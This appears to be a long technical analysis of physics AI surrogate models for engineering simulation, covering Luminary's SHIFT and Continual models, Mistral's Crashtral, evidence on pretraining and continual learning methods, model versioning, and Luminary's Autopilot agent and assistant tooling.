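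Luminary designed SHIFT-Wing for transonic flight, in which the aircraft stays below the speed of sound but the air over parts of the wing exceeds it. That air forms a shock where it slows again, a sudden jump in pressure that moves when the wing's shape or speed changes slightly. Surrogates tend to blur these jumps. GeoTransolver's low error on Luminary's wings is only weak evidence that it predicts shocks accurately, because that error is for flight at half the speed of sound, where shocks are normally absent.

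Warner (2025) claims in *A New Structural Advantage* a speedup of more than 1,000 times for Northrop Grumman's thruster nozzle model. To check accuracy, Luminary Cloud compared the network with a CFD solver, and separately compared its own solver with an experiment. If both comparisons came out well, the network should be close to reality, but errors from the two steps can add up. A direct comparison with a measured nozzle would show whether the network is accurate. In March 2026, Luminary's Juan Alonso confirmed to Tegler that the collaboration had not yet led to any hardware.

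Alonso told Aerospace America, in an interview about the three defence models, about the effort it takes to generate 20,000 variants of an aircraft. The article does not connect that number to a particular model, but if it is the size of the SHIFT-CCA dataset, that dataset would be about twenty times as large as SHIFT-SUV's at launch. Tegler calls the models "bespoke", and Alonso's main selling point was that Luminary's platform lets a team build such a model in a week instead of years. This is an argument for building many narrow models quickly, which is almost the opposite of building one large model.

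Alonso's figure of 1 percent should also be given with the range of problems it covers. Dan Turner, who leads an AI programme at Sandia National Laboratories, told Tegler that physics models can work well for a problem close to their training data, such as a new winglet variant at a company with decades of winglet data. He thought the real test was a case outside that data, where an error as low as 4 percent would be "astounding".

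Luminary makes its strongest claim about transfer for SHIFT-Crash. DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction* reports the company's claim that the model carries what it learns about crashes from one vehicle programme to the next, and even between vehicle classes, so each new programme needs fewer simulations. The dataset is big for this field. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* describes networks trained on 150 detailed crashes of one car body, which captured the overall deformation but did not match the solver. DEVELOP3D puts a typical frontal crash simulation at 10 to 12 hours on a computing cluster, and at that speed 5,000 of them would occupy one cluster for about six years.

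All 5,000 simulations, however, started from the same small car. A network can learn from them how a Yaris crumples when its parts change, but they include no second vehicle on which Luminary could have measured transfer. The reported error is less than 3 percent, but it is unclear what quantity that is a percentage of. SHIFT-Crash therefore uses a lot of data compared with earlier crash models, but the data covers a narrow range, and no published figure supports the claim that the model transfers to other vehicles. The same is broadly true of SHIFT-SUV.

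### A crash model trained on eight vehicles

A competitor has since published the kind of numbers that SHIFT-Crash lacks. On December 3, 2026, the French AI company Mistral presented Crashtral, which predicts how a vehicle deforms in a frontal crash. Mistral concluded from its tests that one pretrained model can serve many vehicles, and that its accuracy improves steadily with more data and more parameters, as it does in language models.

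*Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) describes how researchers generated 55,049 crashes of ten public vehicle models and pretrained Crashtral on 39,824 of them, from eight vehicles. They built versions with 29 million, 358 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The network groups neighbouring elements of each metal part into patches, which reduces a vehicle from about a million elements to about 10,000 patches. It then runs attention between the patches, which, like the slices in Transolver, keep the number of comparisons manageable. Additional units represent the welds, bolts and other joints that hold parts together.

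Making Crashtral larger improved its accuracy only slightly. On a single pickup truck, the average error in the position of the metal was 7.80 millimetres with the smallest version and 7.11 with the largest, a 9 percent improvement from about fifty times as many parameters. If the error follows a power law, doubling the model's size lowers the error by only 1.6 percent. Even the smallest Crashtral was more accurate than every size of the best rival architecture, whose errors ranged from 9.22 to 8.48 millimetres. Size may matter more when a model has to cover many vehicles, and Razzaq notes that the advantage of training across vehicles depends on scale.

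With pretraining alone, Crashtral's error on an unfamiliar pickup was 106.2 millimetres, too large to judge whether the cabin stays intact. Fine-tuning on 100 simulations of the new truck reduced the error to 16.9 millimetres. Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*, reports that the model needed 44 simulations to adapt to an unfamiliar truck, compared with 108 for a single-vehicle baseline. The saving was greater on meshes ten times finer than those in pretraining, where Crashtral reached an error of about 3 percent with one eighteenth of the simulations that training from scratch required.

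These results make Luminary's claim about SHIFT-Crash more believable in that they show knowledge of crashes does transfer between vehicles. But they also make it less believable, because a model trained on eight vehicles was still off by more than ten centimetres on a new one until it was trained on new simulations, and there is no reason to expect better from a model trained on only one.

Crashtral's dataset also covers a narrow range, since every crash in it is a full-frontal impact with a rigid wall at 56.3 kilometres per hour. The network takes impact speed as an input, but it cannot have learned the effect of changing the speed, because the speed was the same throughout training. A car travelling at 64 kilometres per hour has 29 percent more kinetic energy than one at 56.3. The simulations are also simpler than industrial ones. They took about 12 million core-hours in total, or some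 220 each, whereas a ten-hour production run on 500 processor cores uses 5,000. Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027, and until then outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, is already trying the model on its own crash data.

### Pretraining on other kinds of physics

Some researchers want a single model to learn many kinds of physics and apply what it learns from one to another. Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* describes such a model, Walrus, from the Polymathic AI research collaboration. In engineering, a company could then use its airflow simulations, which may be plentiful, to help predict crashes or heat transfer.

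*Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) explains why this might work. Many physical equations share the same terms. Advection is the transport of something by a flow, as when wind carries smoke along, and diffusion is its gradual spreading from places where there is a lot of it to places where there is little. In one dimension, an equation with both reads

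$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+a\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=D\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where $u$ is the concentration of smoke, $a$ the speed of the wind and $D$ the rate of spreading. With $a$ set to zero, the same equation describes heat moving through a metal bar. A network that has already learned to shift and smooth a pattern should need fewer examples of any new equation built from these terms. The argument is weaker for phenomena that the shared terms do not describe, such as a crack opening in a solid.

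*Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It used Poseidon, with about 21 million parameters, and MORPH, with about 7 million, both pretrained mostly on fluid flow. One task was to predict where the layers of a multi-material target end up after an explosive shock, and the other was to predict the final pattern of cracks in tungsten. Both required predicting the final state directly from the initial one. The team fine-tuned each network on datasets of 100 to 1,600 shock simulations and 4,000 to 64,000 crack simulations, and trained copies from random weights for comparison.

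Pretraining helped Poseidon on both tasks, but less as the datasets grew. Even with few simulations, training from scratch gave at most about twice the error of fine-tuning. MORPH gained less from pretraining on the shocks and did worse with it on the cracks. The choice of network mattered at least as much as pretraining. MORPH trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned Poseidon on the shocks at every dataset size and matched it on the cracks. Part of MORPH's lead on the shocks may come from resolution. Poseidon accepts only a grid of 128 by 128 points, so the team had to shrink images of 1,120 by 400 points. This discarded about 96 percent of the points in a problem where the exact position of a boundary matters.

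Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* They trained five architectures, including Poseidon and MORPH, on eight kinds of dynamics, such as chemical reactions that spread, turbulent flow and waves. They tested each architecture in a version trained from scratch and in three pretrained sizes. Each network predicted ten frames of a simulation from the previous five. The researchers varied how complicated the starting pattern was and how much changed between frames, in some tests beyond anything in the training data.

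In 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and physics, the pretrained network did worse than a network of the same size trained from scratch. Larger pretrained models did worse than the smallest in a quarter of the comparisons. Pretraining and size helped more often than they hurt, but an engineer could not rely on either for a given problem. When the changes between frames were larger or smaller than in training, the error rose to as much as seven or eight times its usual level. Training on more complicated cases lowered the error on familiar cases, but unfamiliar conditions then raised it by a larger factor.

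Average scores would have hidden much of this. On the easiest dynamics, the median error was about 1 percent of the field's overall size. On waves, under conditions included in its training data, one version of MORPH had an error of 133 percent, which is worse than the 100 percent error from predicting zero everywhere.

Pretraining on similar physics does not always help either. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026), networks pretrained on equations related to the target had an error of 0.186, while networks trained from scratch reached 0.094. With adequate data from the new problem, pretraining made results worse for all three target equations. The pretraining covered only four families of equations, so a more varied collection might still have helped. The networks in the Los Alamos experiments were also far smaller than Crashtral. Together, these studies support pretraining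 when simulations of the new problem are scarce and its physics is close to that in the pretraining data, though a company should still train a small model from scratch to check that pretraining helps.

### One general model or many narrow ones

The main case for a general model is economic. Pretraining saves the most early in a project, when engineers often want answers but have few simulations of the new product. A larger and more varied dataset may also make the model better at everything it covers, as Mistral found when its model for eight vehicles outperformed models trained on one vehicle each. Jacomo Corbo, the chief executive of PhysicsX, told Genkina that his team sees error fall predictably as its models grow and that bigger models need less and less fine-tuning in new settings, but he gave no figures. Investors evidently find the idea convincing. Dina (2026) reports in *PhysicsX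 raises $300M at $2.4bn for AI physics simulation* that the company's valuation more than doubled in less than a year.

Pretraining Crashtral took 39,824 simulations, and adapting it to a new truck took 64 fewer simulations than the single-vehicle baseline. If every simulation took the same compute, the savings would match the pretraining after about 622 new vehicles. No carmaker develops that many, but a vendor that sells one model to the whole industry could spread the cost over its customers. Far fewer vehicles would be needed if the simulations saved were on fine meshes, because each of those takes far more compute than a simulation used for pretraining.

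Narrow models have the advantage when a company makes the same kind of product year after year and already has thousands of simulations of it. Pretraining then adds little, and a small network trains quickly and fits on modest hardware. A narrow model is also easier to test. An engineer can check a winglet model on a few dozen winglets that cover the range of designs it will be used on, whereas a model for all of aerodynamics needs tests across its whole range, because good accuracy on one kind of flow is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Secrecy also hinders general models, since the most realistic crash and engine simulations belong to competing manufacturers, who are unlikely to pool them.

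Mistral aims for a middle ground of one kind of physics and many products. Johannes Brandstetter, who leads its engineering work, warned in an interview for *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026) that using the same model across many engineering domains may be difficult. PhysicsX has announced broader ambitions but offered less evidence for them. Luminary has so far released a separate SHIFT model for each product family, and it is unclear whether the Continual Large Physics Models combine several families in one network or still use one model per family.

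## What "continual" means for a physics model

Continual learning means training a model further as new data arrive, without starting over and without losing what it has learned. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Retaining knowledge is the hard part, because a neural network trained further on new examples usually becomes less accurate on the old ones, sometimes much less.

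Luminary presents its Continual Large Physics Models as models that users can keep training. It is unclear what triggers an update, whether the update uses simulations, physical tests or operating data, who owns the updated weights, and how accurate an updated model is on old and new cases. It is also unclear which training method Luminary uses. Researchers have developed several, and the product could use any of them or a combination.

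In June 2026, five months before the launch, Luminary's home page described a platform that would "continuously ingest test and operational data", record where the data came from, monitor models in use, trigger retraining and keep an audit trail. Luminary evidently had in mind all three kinds of data and updates that software could start. But "retraining" may mean starting again from random weights. Luminary Cloud's *Product Updates* (2026) lists many changes to the solver and the AI assistant for March to May, but none that lets customers update a trained model.

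Continued training was already available elsewhere. In 2023 Altair, another maker of engineering software, added a restart function to its physicsAI product that let customers add data to a training set and resume training from the existing weights. This saves time, but restarting alone does not protect accuracy on older designs.

### Four ways to use new simulations

Suppose a carmaker has trained a surrogate on 1,000 simulations of an SUV with a square back. Its designers then start on a version with a sloping rear and run 100 simulations of it.

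The carmaker could retrain from scratch by discarding the weights and training on all 1,100 cases. Because the network trains on old and new cars together, it doesn't forget the old ones, but the carmaker needs all its old data and a full training run for every update.

One-off fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and uses only the 100 new cases. The tuned model may be worse on square-backed cars, but this hardly matters because the carmaker still has the original model for those. Luminary's instructions for its SHIFT models follow this pattern and include no step for feeding later data back into the model. AMD's *Fine-Tuning AI Surrogate Models for Physics Simulations with Walrus* takes the same approach with Walrus, Polymathic AI's 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 19 simulated datasets. A company with thirty tasks could end up with thirty separately tuned models.

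In continual learning, the carmaker keeps one model and updates it with the sloping cars, then with whatever comes next, and expects it to stay accurate on all of them.

Active learning concerns an earlier decision, namely which 100 cars to simulate. It can supply data for any of the other three approaches.

Continual learning saves training time, while active learning aims to save simulations, which are often the larger expense. Suppose the carmaker adds 100 simulations every month for a year. If it retrains from scratch each time, the twelve training sets contain 19,800 cases in total, counting repeats. If it instead trains each month on the 100 new cases and 100 old ones, the total is 2,400, about an eighth as many. Either way, it must pay for the same 1,200 solver runs.

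A carmaker that still has all its data and can build a model within a week, as Luminary promises, has little reason to accept the risk of forgetting. The case for continual learning is stronger when data arrive every day or when the old data are unavailable. For example, a customer who licenses a pretrained model without the simulations used to train it cannot retrain it from scratch.

Active learning needs an estimate of where the surrogate is unreliable. A common method is to train several copies of the network from different random weights and compare their predictions for designs that nobody has simulated. If three copies predict a drag of 700, 705 and 710 newtons for one car, and 650, 720 and 790 for another, the second car is the better choice for the next solver run. The engineer adds the result to the training set, retrains the copies and chooses again.

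Luminary already has many of the tools for this. In April 2026 it released Pipelines, which runs hundreds or thousands of variants of a simulation, one for each row of a table. An active-learning program could fill in the rows. It is unclear whether the Continual models work this way.

The method can miss errors. Copies trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer, and comparing them can't reveal a flaw in the solver's turbulence model. Networks also tend to disagree most about strange shapes, including some that no one would build and on which the solver may never converge. If the program picks 100 designs at once by disagreement alone, many may be nearly identical. Engineers usually limit the range of candidates and require some variety in each batch.

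### How a network forgets

A network uses the same weights to predict the pressure on square-backed and sloping-backed cars. Training it further on only sloping-backed cars changes those weights to lower the error on those cars. The training loss contains no term for square-backed cars, so nothing stops the error on them from rising. Researchers call this loss of accuracy catastrophic forgetting.

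A model with a single weight, $\theta$, shows the effect. Let the loss on the old task be $\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$, and the loss on the new task be $(\theta-2)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=2$. After training on the old task, the weight is 0. Each step of training on the new task alone then subtracts a small multiple of the new loss's slope from the weight. With a multiple of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.72, 0.98 and on towards 2. The new loss falls from 4 towards 0 while the old loss rises from 0 towards 4.

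A simple remedy is to add a penalty for leaving the old value, with a strength $\lambda$ that the engineer chooses:

$$L(\theta)=(\theta-2)^2+\lambda\,\theta^2$$

The slope of this function is zero at $\theta=2/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ the weight settles at 1, and the loss is 1 on each task.

| How the engineer trains on the new task | Final weight | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 4 |
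| New task alone | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Weak penalty, $\lambda=1/3$ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong penalty, $\lambda=3$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

No choice of $\lambda$ brings both losses to zero, because one weight cannot be both 0 and 2. The penalty only affects how the error is split between the tasks.

Real networks have millions of weights, which gives them room to avoid the conflict. Take two weights, and suppose the old loss is $\theta_1^2$, so the second weight has no effect on the old task. The new loss is $(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$. Starting from zero, training on the new task alone moves both weights equally and ends at 1 and 1, where the old loss is 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks perfectly, so this forgetting was avoidable. It happened because the new loss depends only on the sum of the weights, and so doesn't favor keeping the first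 one at zero.

An engineer can measure forgetting by testing the model on old cases before and after an update:

$$\text{forgetting}=E_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}}-E_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}}$$

This requires a test set for every product family, and those cases must never enter training, even as reminders. Testing accuracy on the new product is not enough. For instance, fine-tuning made Mistral's Crashtral far more accurate on an unfamiliar pickup, but that improvement does not show how well the tuned copy predicts the vehicles from its pretraining.

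### Replay, penalties and adapters

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a survey of networks that solve families of physical equations, lists three remedies, which are mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to important weights, and enlarging the network. Its example is a climate model that has to handle new conditions as atmospheric carbon dioxide rises while still reproducing the earlier ones.

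The first and simplest remedy is **replay**. The engineer keeps a selection of old cases and mixes some of them with new ones in each training step. In the two-weight example, the loss becomes the sum of the old and new losses, and training reaches a solution where both are zero. With one weight, equal shares of old and new data give the same compromise as $\lambda=1$.

The main questions are how many old cases to keep and which ones. Keeping the airflow values for 50 of the 500 DrivAerML cars requires about 150 gigabytes, which is manageable. A random selection represents ordinary cars well but may miss the one case with unusually high drag. If the store has a fixed size, each family's share shrinks as families are added. A store of 100 cases can hold 50 per family when there are two families, but only 10 per family when there are ten.

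The old model can also provide the reminders, a method called distillation. Before the update, the engineer saves a copy of the network, $f_{\text{old}}$, and then penalises the new network for departing from the copy's predictions on old inputs:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|f_\theta(x_k)-f_{\text{old}}(x_k)\right\|^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of old inputs and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The engineer needs to store the old shapes and operating conditions, but not the solver's results for them, so a DrivAerML car takes up roughly 10 megabytes instead of 3 gigabytes. But the new network also copies the old one's mistakes.

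**Elastic weight consolidation.** The second remedy needs no old data during the update. Researchers at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training and $F_i$ measures how much that weight matters to the old task. After the old training, and while the old cases are still available, the program nudges each weight in its calculations and records how strongly the predictions respond. For a model trained on squared errors, $F_i$ is proportional to the average squared response. A weight that hardly affects the old predictions gets a value near zero and can move freely, while an important one behaves as if a stiff spring held it in place.

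For the old loss $\theta^2$, the importance is 2, so with $\lambda=1$ the penalty is $\theta^2$, as in the table. The method does better with two weights. The first has an importance of 2 and the second has none, so training leaves the first at 0 and moves the second to 2, which brings both losses to zero. A penalty of equal strength on both weights would move each to two thirds, leaving a loss of about 0.44 on each task.

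EWC needs little storage. For a network the size of the largest GeoTransolver version, with 29 million weights, the old weights and their importances take up about 230 megabytes. But the importances become less reliable as the weights move away from their old values. The formula also treats each weight separately, so it penalises changes to two weights even when their effects on the old predictions cancel out. After many updates, most weights may matter to some earlier predictions, and the network can then hardly learn anything new.

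**Adapters.** With the third remedy, the engineer freezes the old weights and gives each task some extra ones. In the one-weight example, $\theta$ stays at 0 and the new task gets an adapter of 2, which the program adds only when it handles that task. Both losses are then zero. In a large network, an adapter often takes the form of two thin matrices whose product changes a big one:

$$W_{\text{task}}=W+BA$$

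If $W$ is 512 by 512, it has 262,144 weights. With a 512 by 8 $B$ and an 8 by 512 $A$, the adapter has only 8,192, about 3 percent as many.

Since $W$ never changes, removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. The hard part is then choosing the right adapter. An SUV with a slightly sloping rear may belong to either family, and the two adapters may predict different drag values for it. In the one-weight example, using the wrong adapter gives a loss of 4, as bad as complete forgetting. Separate adapters also prevent what the network learns from sloping cars from improving its predictions for square-backed ones, and this kind of sharing is one of the reasons to want a large model.

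### Tests on engineering problems

Most research on continual learning has dealt with classification, such as recognising a growing list of objects in photographs. A classifier can get a new output for each new class, whereas a surrogate that predicts drag has one output for all cars, and each update changes that output.

*Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) therefore adapted the tests to engineering. It proposed three ways data might arrive. Designs could be grouped by the value to predict, so that the model might learn low-drag cars first and high-drag cars later. They could instead be grouped by their inputs, as when a company moves to a new type of body. Or the model could have to predict additional quantities. The paper applied two of these scenarios to five datasets of three-dimensional designs, which gave nine benchmarks for comparing replay,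 EWC and gradient episodic memory with naive incremental training, in which the network trains on each new group in turn.

Gradient episodic memory also stores old cases, but uses them to check each step before taking it. If the step would raise the loss on the old cases, the program changes the step's direction as little as possible to avoid this. In the two-weight example with a step multiple of 0.1, the first step moves both weights to 0.4. From then on the method holds the first weight there, and the second goes to 1.6. The new loss reaches zero, and the old loss ends at 0.16 instead of 1.

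The study found that the existing methods significantly reduced forgetting compared with naive training and also improved accuracy on unfamiliar cases. This supports the basic idea behind Luminary's product, which addresses the same kind of problem. But naive training is the easiest baseline to beat. Retraining on all the data is a much harder one, and a manufacturer with a complete archive would choose it instead. Grouping designs by the value to predict also requires that value to be a single number, such as drag. A field model has millions of outputs, so it could stay accurate on drag while losing accuracy on the flow behind the mirrors.

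*Replay-Based Continual Learning for Physics-Informed Neural Operators* (2026) studies neural operators built as transformers, which are closer to the networks that Physics AI companies use. It combines replay with distillation from the old model. Because the networks are physics-informed, a new case needs no solver run, so updates take less computation where the method works. However, a penalty for violating the equations is harder to reduce in turbulent flow than in the smooth problems that researchers often use.

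The same work describes an earlier approach that resembles adapters. The network has several sub-networks, called experts, and gates that determine how much each expert contributes. For a new equation, the engineer freezes the experts and trains only the gates. The old equations keep their own gate settings, so the network forgets nothing, but it can learn only what some combination of its experts can express. *Replay-Based Continual Learning for Physics-Informed Neural Operators* calls research on the subject relatively limited, so in November 2026 Luminary was selling a capability that researchers had only begun to study for this kind of network.

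### New data that contradict the old

All these remedies assume that the old data are right. This is often reasonable for simulations of the same physics, because the airflow around last year's car has not changed. In practice, however, the solver, the mesh and the measurements change.

In March 2026, for example, Luminary added an option to its solver that switches to a more robust numerical scheme wherever the solver detects a shock. Such schemes usually smear a shock slightly, so the computed pressure on the same wing at the same speed may be somewhat different with the option on. If a customer ran old simulations without the option and new ones with it, the network may be trained on different pressures for the same wing and speed, with no information that explains the difference. In May, Luminary added columns to its results table that show the meshing method, materials and turbulence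 model of each run. A customer could use them to keep incompatible simulations apart.

Physical tests conflict with simulations more often, which Jacomo Corbo of PhysicsX described to Genkina as an opportunity. When a simulation disagrees with an experiment, engineers often struggle to find out why and to correct the simulation. Corbo argues that it is much easier to add a few measurements to a network's training, without needing to know where the model went wrong, and that the network can become more accurate than the simulations it learned from.

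The small number of measurements is a problem for this argument. Suppose the solver gives a drag of 300 newtons for a car and a wind tunnel gives 310. If the training set contains 50 simulations of nearly this shape and one test, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all 51 values, or 300.2 newtons, so the test has almost no effect. If the engineer gives the test as much weight as the 50 simulations together, the prediction is 305, which matches neither result. Replay and EWC make the problem worse because they pull the network back towards the solver's answer, which the engineer wants it to forget.

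A better solution is to tell the network which values come from simulations and which from tests, or to train a second, small model on the difference between them. The network can then learn the details from the simulations and correct their small error by 10 newtons. Whether the correction holds for other cars depends on what caused the error. If the solver misplaces the point where air separates from the rear window, a car with a different rear needs a different correction. If the extra drag came from the struts that hold the car in the wind tunnel, the correction doesn't apply to cars on the road. Corbo is right that engineers can train the network without knowing the cause, but they need to know it before they rely on the network for a new shape.

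Operating data are even harder to use. An aircraft in service does not record the exact wind around it, its surface gathers dirt and small dents, and its sensors drift. A model trained on the aircraft's fuel consumption may attribute drag to the wing's shape when insects on the leading edge caused it. Luminary would have to separate these effects to carry out its plan to connect models to products in operation, and it is unclear how the company would do this.

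### Confidential shapes

The secrecy that keeps manufacturers from pooling their simulations also limits how a shared model can be updated. If Luminary trained one model on all its customers' designs, each customer would benefit from the others' simulations but risk exposing its own, because networks can retain details of individual training cases. A competitor could try many similar shapes and look for a region where the model is unusually accurate, which would suggest that someone had simulated designs there.

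The safer arrangement is to give each customer a separate model, updated only with that customer's data. Luminary has the infrastructure for this. *Luminary Introduces Luminary Private Cloud* (Luminary Cloud, February 2026) announced a version of the platform for "air-gapped" defence and aerospace environments, where computers have no connection to outside networks. In such a deployment, the customer's shapes stay on its own machines, and the updated weights can stay there too. If they do, the customer's data do not change the vendor's general model, and "continual" refers to updates from one company's data alone.

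Each remedy affects confidentiality differently. Replay requires keeping old designs for as long as the model keeps learning, which may conflict with a contract that requires their deletion. EWC keeps only weights and importances, but these still carry traces of the designs. Adapters make ownership easiest to divide, since the vendor can own the general weights and the customer can own the adapter. Deleting the adapter when the contract ends completely removes the influence of the customer's data. If the data were also used to train the shared weights, the only certain way to remove their influence is to retrain without them.

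Adapters can lose accuracy, however, when the vendor improves the general model. In the one-weight example, the customer's adapter of 2 is correct as long as the general weight is 0. If the vendor moves that weight to 0.5, the sum becomes 2.5 and the customer's loss rises from 0 to 0.25, even though the adapter hasn't changed. After every update to the general model, the customer must therefore either stay on the old version or retrain the adapter.

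### When an update changes an earlier answer

Suppose a team used a surrogate model in March to choose between two wings. The model predicted 251 counts of drag for wing A and 254 for wing B, so the team chose A and began detailed design. In June, after an update, the same model predicts 255 counts for A and 253 for B. The update may well have lowered the model's average error, and both sets of predictions may lie within its normal error. But the team's recorded choice of A no longer matches the model's predictions.

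Neither prediction proves which wing is better. To find out, the team would have to run the solver on both wings, using meshes fine enough to resolve a difference of two or three counts, or measure them in a wind tunnel. Before that, the team needs to know that the answer has changed, which depends on what it recorded in March.

MLSysBook's *ML Operations*, a textbook chapter on running machine learning systems, covers data versioning, automated retraining, and rules that keep models reproducible and auditable in regulated fields. For a physics model, a usable record would link each prediction to the exact weights, the training cases, the solver settings behind those cases, and the geometry file. The model's name is not enough if its weights change every week. Keeping every version takes little storage. A network of 29 million weights takes up about 116 megabytes, so ten years of weekly versions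 would need about 60 gigabytes, roughly as much as the airflow data for 20 cars in DrivAerML.

Keeping old weights lets a team reproduce an answer, but someone must also decide when a new version may replace the current one. C3 AI's *Best Practices in Ongoing Operations* recommends a carefully checked reference dataset that sets the limits within which a model must perform. It also describes a "champion" model, which serves users, and a "challenger", which makes predictions for the same cases in the background without anyone acting on them. An engineering team could run an updated surrogate as the challenger for a few weeks and list the designs for which the two predictions differ by more than a set number of counts.

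This is harder in engineering than in online business. A shop learns within days whether a customer bought the product its model recommended, but a drag prediction remains unchecked until someone runs a solver or builds the part. The team therefore has to set aside solver runs for the comparison. Designs on which the two versions disagree are good candidates for these runs, and the results can also serve as new training data.

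Design teams will often prefer to freeze a model version for a whole project, even when a more accurate one is available. Every candidate design is then evaluated with the same model, so any error they share does not change their ranking. The team can switch to the new version at a planned review, recompute the close decisions, and use the solver to confirm any that changed. Luminary's promise of an audit trail in June 2026 fits this practice, but it is unclear whether users of the Continual models can hold a version fixed, return to an earlier one, or see which past predictions an update has altered.

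## What the Autopilot agent does

Luminary presents Autopilot as an agent for simulation studies, but much else about it is unclear. The open questions include what an engineer must supply at the start, which steps the agent takes alone and which need a person's approval, when it runs a solver rather than a surrogate model, and whether any customer has finished a study with it. Luminary's earlier work gives a better idea of the kind of agent the company was aiming for.

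The closest description comes from NVIDIA, which by June 2026 had presented agents from more than a dozen engineering software companies at the COMPUTEX trade fair in Taipei. One was a "long-running AI engineer" that Luminary was building to train surrogate models. The agent generates the simulation data, selects a type of network, trains it and later retrains it. It produces a model for other people to use, whereas the engineer in the wing study wants the drag of particular wings. NVIDIA published a video from Luminary with the description but gave no figures for the agent's speed or accuracy. Autopilot may have grown out of this project.

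When an agent chooses the network with the lowest measured error, that measurement is likely to understate the network's true error. Suppose the agent trains twenty networks that all have a true error of 3.0 percent, and chance in the selection of test cases shifts each measured error independently by about 0.2 percentage points. The lowest measured error will then typically be about 2.6 percent. With two hundred networks it would be below 2.5 percent, although none of them is any better. People who compare many networks have the same problem, but an agent can compare far more of them overnight. The usual remedy is to measure the chosen network's error on a second test set that played no part in the choice.

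Luminary's agent runs on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's open blueprint for long-running agents. Developers can combine NemoClaw with different harnesses, the tools, instructions and checks that turn a language model into an agent. NemoClaw's core, OpenShell, controls which files, networks and tools each agent can reach. A company could use OpenShell to keep the agent away from the second test set, or to stop it from sending a confidential shape to an outside website. OpenShell controls only access, so a person or other software still has to check whether a simulation converged.

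In an undated job advertisement, *LLM Engineer*, Luminary sought someone to design a "Physics AI Copilot" that would "autonomously execute complex engineering workflows", which comes closer to a full simulation study. The copilot would connect language models to solvers, mesh tools, and the programs that train and run surrogates, so it could in principle use either kind of prediction. It would also search engineering documents and past results, and keep track of long working sessions. The job includes running language models on the company's own machines. That would be useful for Luminary's air-gapped platform, where an agent can't reach a language model over the internet. The advertisement only shows what Luminary hoped to build, and it is unclear whether the copilot became Autopilot.

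### Who chooses the next step

Software companies use the word "agent" loosely. A practical way to tell these tools apart is by who chooses the next step during a study.

With a script, the engineer chooses every step in advance, including what to do if a run fails. An optimiser picks the next design using a mathematical rule that compares the results so far, but the engineer decides beforehand which dimensions it may change and which quantity it should improve. An assistant proposes a step and waits for the engineer to accept it. With an agent, the language model chooses a step, takes it, reads the result and chooses again, until it reaches the goal or a limit someone has set.

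One tool can include another. For example, an agent may write a script or start an optimiser. Whatever the product is called, an engineer is using the agent as an assistant if its settings make it ask permission before every run.

### Luminary's assistant and its tools

By this definition, Luminary started with an assistant. In July 2025, Luminary Cloud (2025) announced that the assistant would need the user's confirmation before it generated a mesh, "helping prevent unexpected actions". This is a sensible point to ask for confirmation because every later result depends on the mesh. In August, the assistant gained the ability to set up force calculations and to change reference values and stopping conditions. These settings also matter, because the reference values include the area that the engineer got wrong in the half-wing example, and the stopping conditions determine when the solver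 stops correcting its answer. Luminary Cloud mentioned a confirmation only for the mesh.

That July the company also released its first tool server, which used the Model Context Protocol. The server gave coding agents in editors such as VS Code and Cursor access to a user's live projects, so the agents could write working code for Luminary's platform. Outside agents could help with a study, but mainly by writing code.

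Luminary repeatedly changed the language model behind its assistant. In October 2025, it moved the assistant and the notebook's coding agent to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Luminary Cloud, 2025). The assistant switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in December, and in January 2026 the company added support for GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (Luminary Cloud, 2026). Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 followed in May, and Opus 4.8 in June. A week later, users could choose the model themselves.

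Luminary has changed the language model five times in eight months and evidently treats it as a replaceable part, which lets customers benefit quickly from better models. But the agent may respond to the same request with different choices after a change. A team that wants to reproduce an agent's study therefore has to record the language model's version as well as the weights of any surrogate.

In May 2026 Luminary Cloud let all the agents in its assistant search the web, and listed four of them: supervisor, setup, data analytics and recommender. The exact division of work is unclear, but the names suggest that the supervisor passes each request to a specialist. The setup agent would fill in the physics and boundary conditions, the data analytics agent would work on the results, and the recommender would suggest what to try next.

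Pipelines, the batch tool that Luminary released in early access in April 2026, is a script in the sense used here. The engineer defines a chain of stages, such as reading the shape, building the mesh and running the solver, and each stage waits for the one before it. A table supplies the values for each run. It works with Named Variables, an older feature that lets an engineer define a quantity once, such as the sweep of a wing, and change it from run to run. The release included a tutorial on a wing attached to an aircraft body.

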